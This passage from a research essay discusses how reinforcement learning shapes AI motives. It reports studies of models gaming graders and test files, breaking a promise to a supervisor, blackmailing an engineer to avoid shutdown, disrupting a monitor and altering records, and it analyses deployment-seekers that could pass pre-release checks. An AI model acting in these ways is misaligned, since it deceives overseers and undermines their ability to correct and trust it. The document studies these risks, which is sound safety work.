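Suppose an agent acts on its developers' intended motive in 97% of attempts, and on reward-seeking, deployment-seeking or a distant goal in 1% each. Some of the tests are faulty, so the intended motive earns an average reward of 0.85 while each of the others earns 0.90. Under the natural policy gradient used earlier, with a step size of 1, the three unintended motives together drive about 82% of attempts after 100 steps, but they are still equally common. If reward-seeking had started ten times as common as deployment-seeking, it would have stayed ten times as common.

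In a real network, several motives can act in the same attempt, but the example still shows how a flawed score can displace the intended motive without determining what replaces it. The replacement depends on factors other than reward, which Mallen compares to the prior beliefs that a statistician combines with new evidence.

Simplicity counts against a patchwork of habits, because each kind of task needs its own habit, while a single general motive, such as wanting reward, applies to all of them. When an agent has no suitable habit for a task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens the general motive. A patchwork might still be enough if developers use only a few kinds of scoring.

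Selection for speed favours the patchwork, because habits need little planning. A reward-seeker has to work out what will score well. An agent with a distant goal also has to reason about why scoring well serves that goal. That extra reasoning might fade in the way Carlsmith describes, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake.

One reason to expect training to produce distant goals is that there are so many of them. There are only a few ways to want reward, but an agent might want to achieve many different things after release, and almost any of them would give it a reason to score well in training. If each of a thousand distant goals were a thousandth as likely to arise as reward-seeking, together they would be as likely as reward-seeking. But nobody knows the actual likelihoods, and the number of goals means little without them. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions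 applies here too.

Finally, training can strengthen only what a model tries. Mallen thinks many current models finish training without finding reward hacks that would have scored well, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. A model penalized early for a crude form of cheating might never try a subtler form that would have worked.

Reward-seeking looks more likely than a distant goal because it needs less reasoning and is about as simple. The case for human-like ambition therefore depends heavily on the large number of distant goals, unless something besides reward also favours them.

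### How checks before release change what is fit

Developers usually test a model before deciding whether to release it, so reward alone does not determine which motives last. In one such test, they might honestly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, even if it knew its developers would then retrain it. A deployment-seeker would refuse, as would an agent that needed to be deployed to pursue a distant goal.

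Suppose developers can choose among 100 candidate models, of which 50 have the intended motive, 40 seek reward and 10 seek deployment. If their checks reject 90% of the reward-seekers and 10% of the deployment-seekers, 50 models with the intended motive pass, along with 4 reward-seekers and 9 deployment-seekers. The checks make a randomly chosen model safer, because they raise the share with the intended motive from 50% to 79%. But deployment-seekers now make up 9 of the 13 models with unintended motives, compared with 10 of 50 before.

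The result is worse if no candidate has the intended motive, because honest checks keep finding problems. Developers then have to release a model they know is flawed, train it until the warning signs disappear, or fall behind their competitors. Redwood Research warns that training away these signs could produce a deployment-seeker, a more cautious reward-seeker or an agent with a distant goal. Selecting against an obvious fault could therefore favour something closer to ambition, even if reward alone did not.

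### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that fitness-seekers often lack ambition. An agent that wants a reward of 1 on its current task poses little threat if developers can simply give it that reward. It also has no reason to help other copies of itself at its own expense. It might have more opportunity to gain power if it treated its entire deployment as one episode.

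*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares these preferences to hunger. Natural selection made people care a lot about food, but in much of the world a meal is now cheap. An AI with a similarly modest want becomes dangerous mainly if evading its developers' control is the best way to satisfy that want.

A desire for status is harder to satisfy than hunger because status depends on how one ranks against others. Redwood Research's list of motives includes a wish to earn more reward than other attempts at the same task, and developers could not satisfy every copy of an agent with that motive at once. An agent that seeks to be deployed could also be hard to satisfy if it wanted to do the most important work.

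A very capable agent might be dangerous even if its wants are modest. Mallen argues that such an agent might eventually find that taking control is the most reliable way to get its reward, even if that reward would be easy to provide. An agent's wants could also change after training. A goal like "reward in this episode" may make little sense once episodes have ended, and an agent that thought about this might give more weight to some minor long-term goal.

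Mallen acknowledges in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that he considers the effects of reflection and deliberation the most important thing his model leaves out. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, commented on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that he expects reflection to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. If he is right, knowing which motives did well in training may not help much to predict what such an AI will eventually want.

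### Turner on what reward does

Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that reward is generally not what a trained agent aims at. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it has probably been attending to rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice and collect rubbish. If the robot later learned that a button delivers its reward, it would have no particular reason to press the button, because thoughts about reward did not produce its earlier successes. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

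Turner also rejects the inference that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. If the only object that earns reward is also the only red one, training selects for reaching red things as strongly as for seeking reward. Natural selection likewise favoured fitness without making people want it. In Mallen's terms, Turner expects something like a patchwork. This view is less reassuring about ambition than about reward-seeking, because an agent that succeeded by making money might come to care about making money.

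The scope of Turner's argument is disputed. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument is strongest for policy gradients, which strengthen past behaviour, and weaker for systems that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

Language models also differ from the robot in his example because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that training could strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has, and he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model whose main aim is the reward signal. He distinguishes that aim from exploiting faulty tests, which models often do. A model that writes the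 expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may not be aiming for the reward.

### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported a way to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough to measure this. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 discussed a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39–42%, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

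Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe how they changed a model's beliefs. They trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a false claim as true. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer longer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

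grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader against the users. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented European law.

The researchers used opposing preferences because early trials with only one preference had given misleading results. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, and used them because it concluded that the leadership must support the law. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. The method usually identified the party a model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned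 slightly towards the grader.

The main experiment used four versions of o3 from successive points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as the run progressed, whichever party the grader was set against. Its preferences among the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems and a task involving a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

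In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
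|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Without any invented documents, the late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so most of the gap came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. The researchers tested two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For the cheating and original versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points, respectively.

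The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs. These results still count against the simplest kind of patchwork, because a fixed habit of using comprehensions could not make a model change its style to suit a preference researchers had just invented. But a habit of working out what the grader wants could, and the experiment does not distinguish that habit from a desire for approval.

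The study is relevant to Turner's view but does not refute it. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the late version of o3 answered 4. Here the model chose reward over the task, though the researchers picked the transcript as an illustration. Turner's prediction is about models that reliably make such choices and try to influence the reward signal itself, and the main experiments did not test for that.

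The results also don't show whether the models wanted the grader's approval for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* acknowledges that its definition covers both terminal and instrumental reward-seeking, so a deployment-seeker or an agent with a distant goal could have produced the same gaps. The Apollo researchers think current models are probably closer to the terminal kind, and they would like others to extend the method by changing what a model believes about the grader's power. An agent that pleased the grader only to protect a long-term goal should have less reason to do so if it believed the grader could not affect that goal.

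## How much optimization evolution and reinforcement learning apply

Several motives can earn an agent the same reward, and which one a model develops depends partly on how far training can move it. Natural selection had millions of years to shape human desires, whereas a run of reinforcement learning may last only weeks. The bit, a unit from information theory, provides a common measure of how much selection each process applies.

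One bit of selection halves the possibilities. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of a couple with 16 children, only two of whom survive to reproduce. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings, or 3 bits of selection. If a couple has four children and two survive, that is 1 bit, which Yudkowsky takes as a rough figure for mammals.

All the traits under selection must share these bits. Suppose one mutation gives an animal 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more. Animals with only the first will usually outbreed animals with only the second, so the weaker mutation hardly becomes more common while the stronger one is spreading.

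Bits can also measure the spread of a single trait, with one bit for each doubling of its share of the population. In the earlier example, a taste for status spread from 1% of people to 50% in about 48 generations, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 0.12 bits per generation.

### Speed limits on evolution

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995. He argues that if couples have an average of n offspring, the information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour cannot grow faster in the long run than about log₂(n/2) bits per generation. A population with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed people, for example, gains one bit by becoming entirely blue-eyed. The limit is typically a few bits per generation for the whole organism and a small fraction of a bit for any one part of it.

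Real rates could be much lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Chance would almost never produce all 40 bits at once, so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of 4 bits, each worth a 2% advantage. Each step takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population. The whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the wait for the right mutations.

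The physicist David MacKay got a far higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, every site in the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. If a genome has 10,000 sites set at random, individuals average 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the fitter half breeds, the parents average about 40 more good sites than the whole population, and so do their children. Sex reshuffles the genes and restores the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. For a genome of G sites, the gain is on the order of √G bits per generation, compared with roughly one bit without sex.

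Worden rejects this result because the effects of genes rarely add up so simply. One faulty enzyme, for example, can stop a whole chain of chemical reactions. He concedes that his own proof is not rigorous. Yudkowsky, who had accepted a limit of about one bit per generation, wrote a simulation to check a related calculation of how much information selection can protect from copying errors. The simulation did not confirm the calculation. He still thought a limit of about one bit fitted the evidence, because species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

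A more general bound comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*:

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

D measures, in bits, how far selection has shifted a population from what mutation and chance alone would have produced, and ΔD is the gain in one generation. N is the size of the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies:

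C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

Here x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's fitness divided by the population's average fitness. The angle brackets denote the average of C over the states the population might be in. If all genotypes are equally fit, C is zero and selection adds no information.

Suppose half of a population of 10,000 raises 2.2 children and the other half raises 2.0. The relative fitnesses are 1.048 and 0.952, C is about 0.0016, and the bound is about 33 bits per generation. A single either/or trait takes only about one bit to settle, so the bound can be very loose. Hledík and colleagues give an example with the same population size and a C of 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because strong selection wastes much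 of its effect and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

Population size matters because weak selection uses differences in fitness much more efficiently than strong selection does. If only carriers of a new gene can reproduce, the gene takes over in one generation, but each unit of C yields only one bit of information. If selection only slightly raises the gene's chance of taking over, each unit can yield up to N bits, where N is the population size. Earlier limits were stricter partly because they came from models that left out chance.

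Hledík and colleagues also simulated a trait influenced by 1,000 genes. Selection moved each gene only about 0.09 bits from its neutral state, but together the genes held the trait 88 bits from neutral. If many genes with small effects influence the desire for status, as they do many other traits, selection could have acted on it efficiently. One bit per generation is therefore a convenient round figure for human evolution, but not an established maximum.

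### What a pass or fail can convey

In the date-repair task, an attempt either passes or fails, so its reward can convey at most one bit. It conveys a full bit only when both results are equally likely. If a model passes a share p of its attempts, each result conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model passes two of eight attempts, the pass rate p is 0.25 and each result provides 0.81 bits of information, or about 6.5 bits for all eight. If the model passes 99% of the time, each result provides only 0.08 bits because it is so predictable.

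Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this argument to predict that reinforcement learning can work by changing very little of a model. The company trained models on math problems by adjusting only a small set of added values. Even the smallest set, about 3 million values for a model with 8 billion weights, worked as well as adjusting all the weights. One run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards could convey at most about 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million episodes, so its limit was about 5.3 million bits.

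Pretraining gives a model far more information per token than reinforcement learning does. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token of text provides up to 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one reward, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Reinforcement learning therefore provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per token.

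Ord stresses that these are ceilings and that a model may learn less. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning. For example, a business simulation that scores an agent by its bank balance gives more information than a pass or fail, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The research group Epoch AI replied to Ord that data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

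Reinforcement learning works well despite providing few bits of information because nearly all of them are about succeeding at the task, while pretraining also teaches a model to predict the exact wording of forum comments, which won't help it fix a program.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model is already fairly capable. An untrained network asked to repair a program would fail practically every time, so the rewards would give it almost no information to learn from. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve performance when the model needs only a small change, but it would be impractical for teaching a model English.

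### Thirteen adjustable numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small that change could be. They froze the roughly 7 billion weights of a Qwen model and trained only 13 new numbers, each controlling a fixed pattern of changes across many weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers total 208 bits (26 bytes). Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions raised it to only 83%.

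The model made three passes through 7,500 training problems, attempting each problem four times per pass. The resulting 90,000 rewards could have conveyed up to 90,000 bits, but the change to the model could hold no more than 208 bits.

The size of the improvement depends on how one tests the original model. In a separate set of results from the same researchers, the original model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%, and the trained one scores 91.8%. Those results also cover harder tests, where the gain is clearer. Across six tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training adjusted only 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when it adjusted all the weights. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the full improvement.

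Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, such as by making it write longer solutions. In their experiments, larger models needed fewer adjustable numbers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. The researchers tested only mathematics, so the result is indirect evidence about motives. But it does rule out the simple reassuring argument that a few hundred bits are too few to change a model's behaviour in any important way.

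### Comparing the totals

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, or about 250,000 human generations at 25 years each. If selection added one bit per generation, it would have added about 250,000 bits in that time. A million pass-or-fail reinforcement learning episodes could supply at most a million bits. Other reasonable assumptions give very different totals.

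| Process | Assumption | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | 0.03 bits per generation, as in Worden's example | 7,500 |
| Human evolution | 1 bit per generation | 250,000 |
| Human evolution | 600 bits per generation, as in Hledík and colleagues' illustration | 150 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 320,000 episodes, as in Thinking Machines' mathematics run | At most 320,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 million episodes | At most 1 million |
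| Reinforcement learning | 5.3 million episodes, as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | At most 5.3 million |
| Pretraining | 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each | At most 30 trillion |

The evolutionary totals estimate how much information selection left in a species, whereas the training totals count how much the rewards could convey, whether or not the model kept any of it. The figures therefore don't show that reinforcement learning applies four times as much selection as human evolution did. Morris and colleagues' experiment shows that the amount of information a model keeps can be very different from the amount its rewards could convey.

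A life is a closer match to a training episode than a generation is. If an average of 10,000 people in each generation had the chance to become parents, 250,000 generations contain 2.5 billion lives, each ending with some number of surviving children. That is 2,500 times as many trials as a training run with a million episodes.

Biologists have not agreed on how to measure the information that selection creates. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) criticizes the common method of counting the places in a genome where a change would reduce fitness. In the paper's model, the effect of every site depends on all the others. A genome of 5 million sites stops evolving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would do harm. The usual method would measure 10 million bits of information created by selection, although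 almost the whole sequence is still random.

Every total in the table also covers all traits combined. Much of the selection in human evolution concerned disease, diet and childbirth, and most of what a coding agent learns from its rewards concerns code, so only a small part of either total could have shaped a desire for status or resources.

### Computing power for reinforcement learning

Developers have been devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the same firm, the leading companies were intent on scaling it up. The following month, Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes coding software, had used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for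 its new model as for the previous one. Post-training the new model took more computing power than pretraining it.

That is one company's specialized model, and the largest developers disclose less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, but this total does not show how much went to reinforcement learning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares the resources now needed for complete post-training at the frontier with those needed for pretraining in early 2023.

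Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their top speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation in reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as one in pretraining. A developer that devoted a third of its training operations to reinforcement learning would therefore spend half its chip time on it.

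If tasks get longer as computing power grows, the number of bits grows more slowly than the computing power. Suppose a developer's agents write 10 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. Episodes of 10,000 tokens would produce a billion rewards, but episodes of a million tokens would produce only 10 million. Longer tasks make acquiring resources more useful to an agent, as the server example showed, but they also provide fewer results from which the agent can learn this.

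### Building a drive or bringing one forward

Natural selection had to build the first drives from nothing, but it had far longer than the 250,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Worden estimates that animals with brains have lived for about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into brain design, the total is at most 10 million bits. At the same rate, the human line would have added 25,000 bits since the separation, or 0.25% of that total.

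The desire for high rank is probably much older than that separation, because male monkeys and apes gain even more from rank than men do. Selection among early humans could therefore act on an existing drive. It may have made people keener on prestige or more willing to join forces against a bully.

A pretrained model has already read about founders, politicians and conquerors, and can write convincingly as any of them. Suppose an ambitious character guides the model in one attempt out of 1,000. Making that character guide every attempt takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of selection. In the Alice experiment, the two characters were equally common at first, so choosing between them took only one bit.

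Suppressing the ambitious character takes even less optimization by this measure, about 0.0014 bits, because it rules out only one possibility in 1,000. If the character already guided half of the attempts, promoting it and suppressing it would each take one bit.

These are minimums, and real training would need many more rewards, because most of the information in them is about other things. Training also provides little evidence about a character that rarely appears. When the agent gathered resources in a tenth of its episodes, measuring the effect to within about 5 percentage points took 1,000 episodes. For a character that appears once in 1,000 episodes, the same precision would take 100,000. As before, a penalty works only if the grader notices the ambition.

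Reinforcement learning supplies so few bits that it is unlikely to build a complicated new drive from nothing, but a pretrained model may already have one. The small number of bits by itself is therefore no reason for either reassurance or alarm.

### Quantity and direction

The amount of selection mainly determines how small an advantage can make a difference. In a population of 10,000, natural selection starts to outweigh chance when a trait raises fitness by about one part in 10,000. A taste for status that brought 10% more children would have far exceeded that threshold.

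Training has a similar threshold. In 5.3 million episodes, a behaviour that appears in half of them needs to raise the success rate by only about 0.1 percentage points to stand out from chance. A behaviour that appears in one in 1,000 episodes needs an advantage of about 1.4 points. These figures are rough because they assume that the tasks are alike and that the model's behaviour stays the same throughout. They suggest that large training runs can already act on small advantages, and that more computing power will lower the threshold further unless longer episodes use up the extra power.

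Whether selection favors a trait depends on how the trait covaries with reward, as in the Price equation. A run with millions of episodes has more than enough data to make acquisition common if it raises the score by 10 points, or rare if it lowers the score by 10 points.

When a behaviour has a large effect on the score, whether training rewards or penalizes it therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training. The amount matters when the effect is slight or the behaviour is rare, because a short run might leave an ambitious tendency unchanged and a much longer one might strengthen it. A developer that increased its reinforcement learning a hundredfold could not assume that the same mix of tasks would remain harmless.

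Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Such a method could test the covariance argument by measuring these pressures on acquisitive behaviour in long tasks, before the behaviour became common enough for ordinary tests to detect.

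## What pretraining and deliberate design add

AI developers start with a model that has learned a huge range of characters from human text. They also choose what to reward, and they can examine the result before releasing it. Human evolution had no finished characters to start from, and nobody guided it the way farmers guided the breeding of domesticated animals. The developers' advantages could help them keep ambition out of a model, but the model could also pick up ambition from text about ambitious people.

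### Characters learned from text

To predict how a story will continue, a model has to work out what the people in it want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then mainly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They expect training to reuse these characters because that is simpler than learning a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses.

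Some of their evidence comes from studying models' internal activity. Researchers trained GPT-4o on harmful examples and found one internal feature that strongly controlled its bad behaviour afterwards. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found that the activity pattern associated with being an assistant exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

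There is reason for hope if modest amounts of reinforcement learning mostly draw out an existing character, as Hubinger thinks. Developers could then pick a conscientious character and strengthen it, rather than build good motives from nothing.

But some of the characters that models learn in pretraining are ambitious. The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the model's completion, he puts his own ambitions first and gives her a lukewarm reference. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal. They expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come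 from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment.

### How cheating can change the character

Training can bring out a bad character that nobody meant to reward. A model that learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, models that had learned to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world.

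Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would do what the training reinforces. The strictest version of this explanation treats each training example as evidence about who the assistant is:

P(character | action) ∝ P(action | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model starts with a weight of 99% on an honest character and 1% on a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, the malicious character would plant a security flaw half the time, and the honest one would leave a flaw by accident 1% of the time. One training example with a flaw raises the malicious character's weight to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have written it, so the example would barely change the weights. Real training changes the weights in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think this strict version is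 somewhat too strong.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that cheating on coding tasks could have the same effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team taught a model ways to cheat, either through invented documents or through its instructions. The team then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program before the tests could fail, and another made every comparison come out as equal.

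Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the misalignment was strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests, which covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to accept the aims of training. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheat was allowed. The last is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting instead of bullying.

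Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on open models in 2026 and got less consistent results. After training on about 70,000 invented documents, two sizes of the Olmo model learned to cheat, but two GPT-OSS models did not. In a test where the model could frame a colleague, four Olmo runs did so 65%, 39%, 25% and 15% of the time. But on two sets of general questions, no more than 7.5% of answers were misaligned. In a separate experiment, a model learned to cheat whether its instructions forbade or invited cheating, and inoculation did not clearly reduce the wider misalignment.

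Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, discover ways to cheat during reinforcement learning. Both learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But their scores on Anthropic's tests for wider misalignment stayed close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before the training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on bad examples.

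In one of Yudelson and Ivanov's tests, the model could speed up a calculation by acquiring more processors than it was entitled to. As training went on, it cheated more on this unfamiliar task, though it also found other methods, mainly doing long calculations in advance. They think their models learned a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them. They suggest that the invented documents in the earlier studies may have taught those studies' models to treat cheating as a single trait of a malicious character. If so, the documents supplied the kind of correlation that spread the name Alice in the earlier experiment.

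*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also found that learned cheating transferred to other tasks only in limited ways. The study trained models on four games with loopholes. The models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate how often they were right, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score they could access. Their performance on the real task sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer monitoring it could have missed the problem. In several cases, the cheating was harder to remove from models that had learned it by reinforcement learning than from models that had copied it from another model's examples.

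*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains a model's motives less than its actions, so developers might instil good motives even with tasks that reward power-seeking. For example, they could tell an agent in a business simulation that ruthless trading is part of the game. But the agent might later mistake a real business for a game, much as Fable 5 excused a skipped refund on the grounds that its customers were simulated.

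### Writing and rewarding a better character

Developers can also write the characters they want into the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, varying only the text about AI. They gave each version multiple-choice questions in which an AI could misbehave to gain something, such as extra resources or protection from shutdown.

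| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% |
| Most of it removed | 31% |
| Usual amount, plus documents about AIs misbehaving | 51% |
| Usual amount, plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. The documents about good behaviour also reduced misaligned choices on questions they did not cover, from 40% to 6%. The benefit persisted after further training on example answers and preferences, but Tice and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning.

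An agent's actions are stronger evidence than its choice between two written answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has written a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

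Explaining the reasons for good behaviour helped more than showing the behaviour alone. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model resisting temptation lowered misconduct on three such tests only from 22% to 15%, but training on examples that also included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. Good results on these tests do not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. In later simulations, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

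OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is less encouraging. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour (roughly 340 million tokens), the second on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without safety training.

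On multiple-choice questions like those Tice and colleagues used, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The version trained on text about good behaviour and the one trained on text about bad behaviour scored about the same on five of seven conversation tests, and each did better on one of the other two. On tasks that required actions, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

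The type of reinforcement learning may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted, but their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's described one character in detail. The amount of text is less likely to explain the contrast with Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of training.

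A more direct method is to reward good character during reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and protection of human agency. The model beat an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 independent tests and did significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The benefit came from the reward and not just from the subject matter, because when the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they checked.

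Another version, which received such rewards only in conversations about health, also cheated less on impossible coding problems. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, but it still cheated a lot. The full version also resisted later training on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. That comparison cannot show whether the rewards for good character caused this resistance or whether any long reinforcement learning would have.

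### Rewarding steps instead of results

Developers can also change when the reward arrives. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as giving the training software a separate reward for each step instead of one total for the whole attempt.

Step-by-step grading can improve performance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that reward models trained on judgements of each step were better at picking correct mathematical solutions from 500 attempts than reward models trained on outcomes. But *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that grading each step requires skilled people, which can be very expensive.

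Grading each step does not by itself remove the incentive to acquire resources. If training still favours the highest total, an agent will accept low scores now for higher ones later, as it does when it sets up a server. *MONA* (2025) proposes to train each action only on its own score:

score for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

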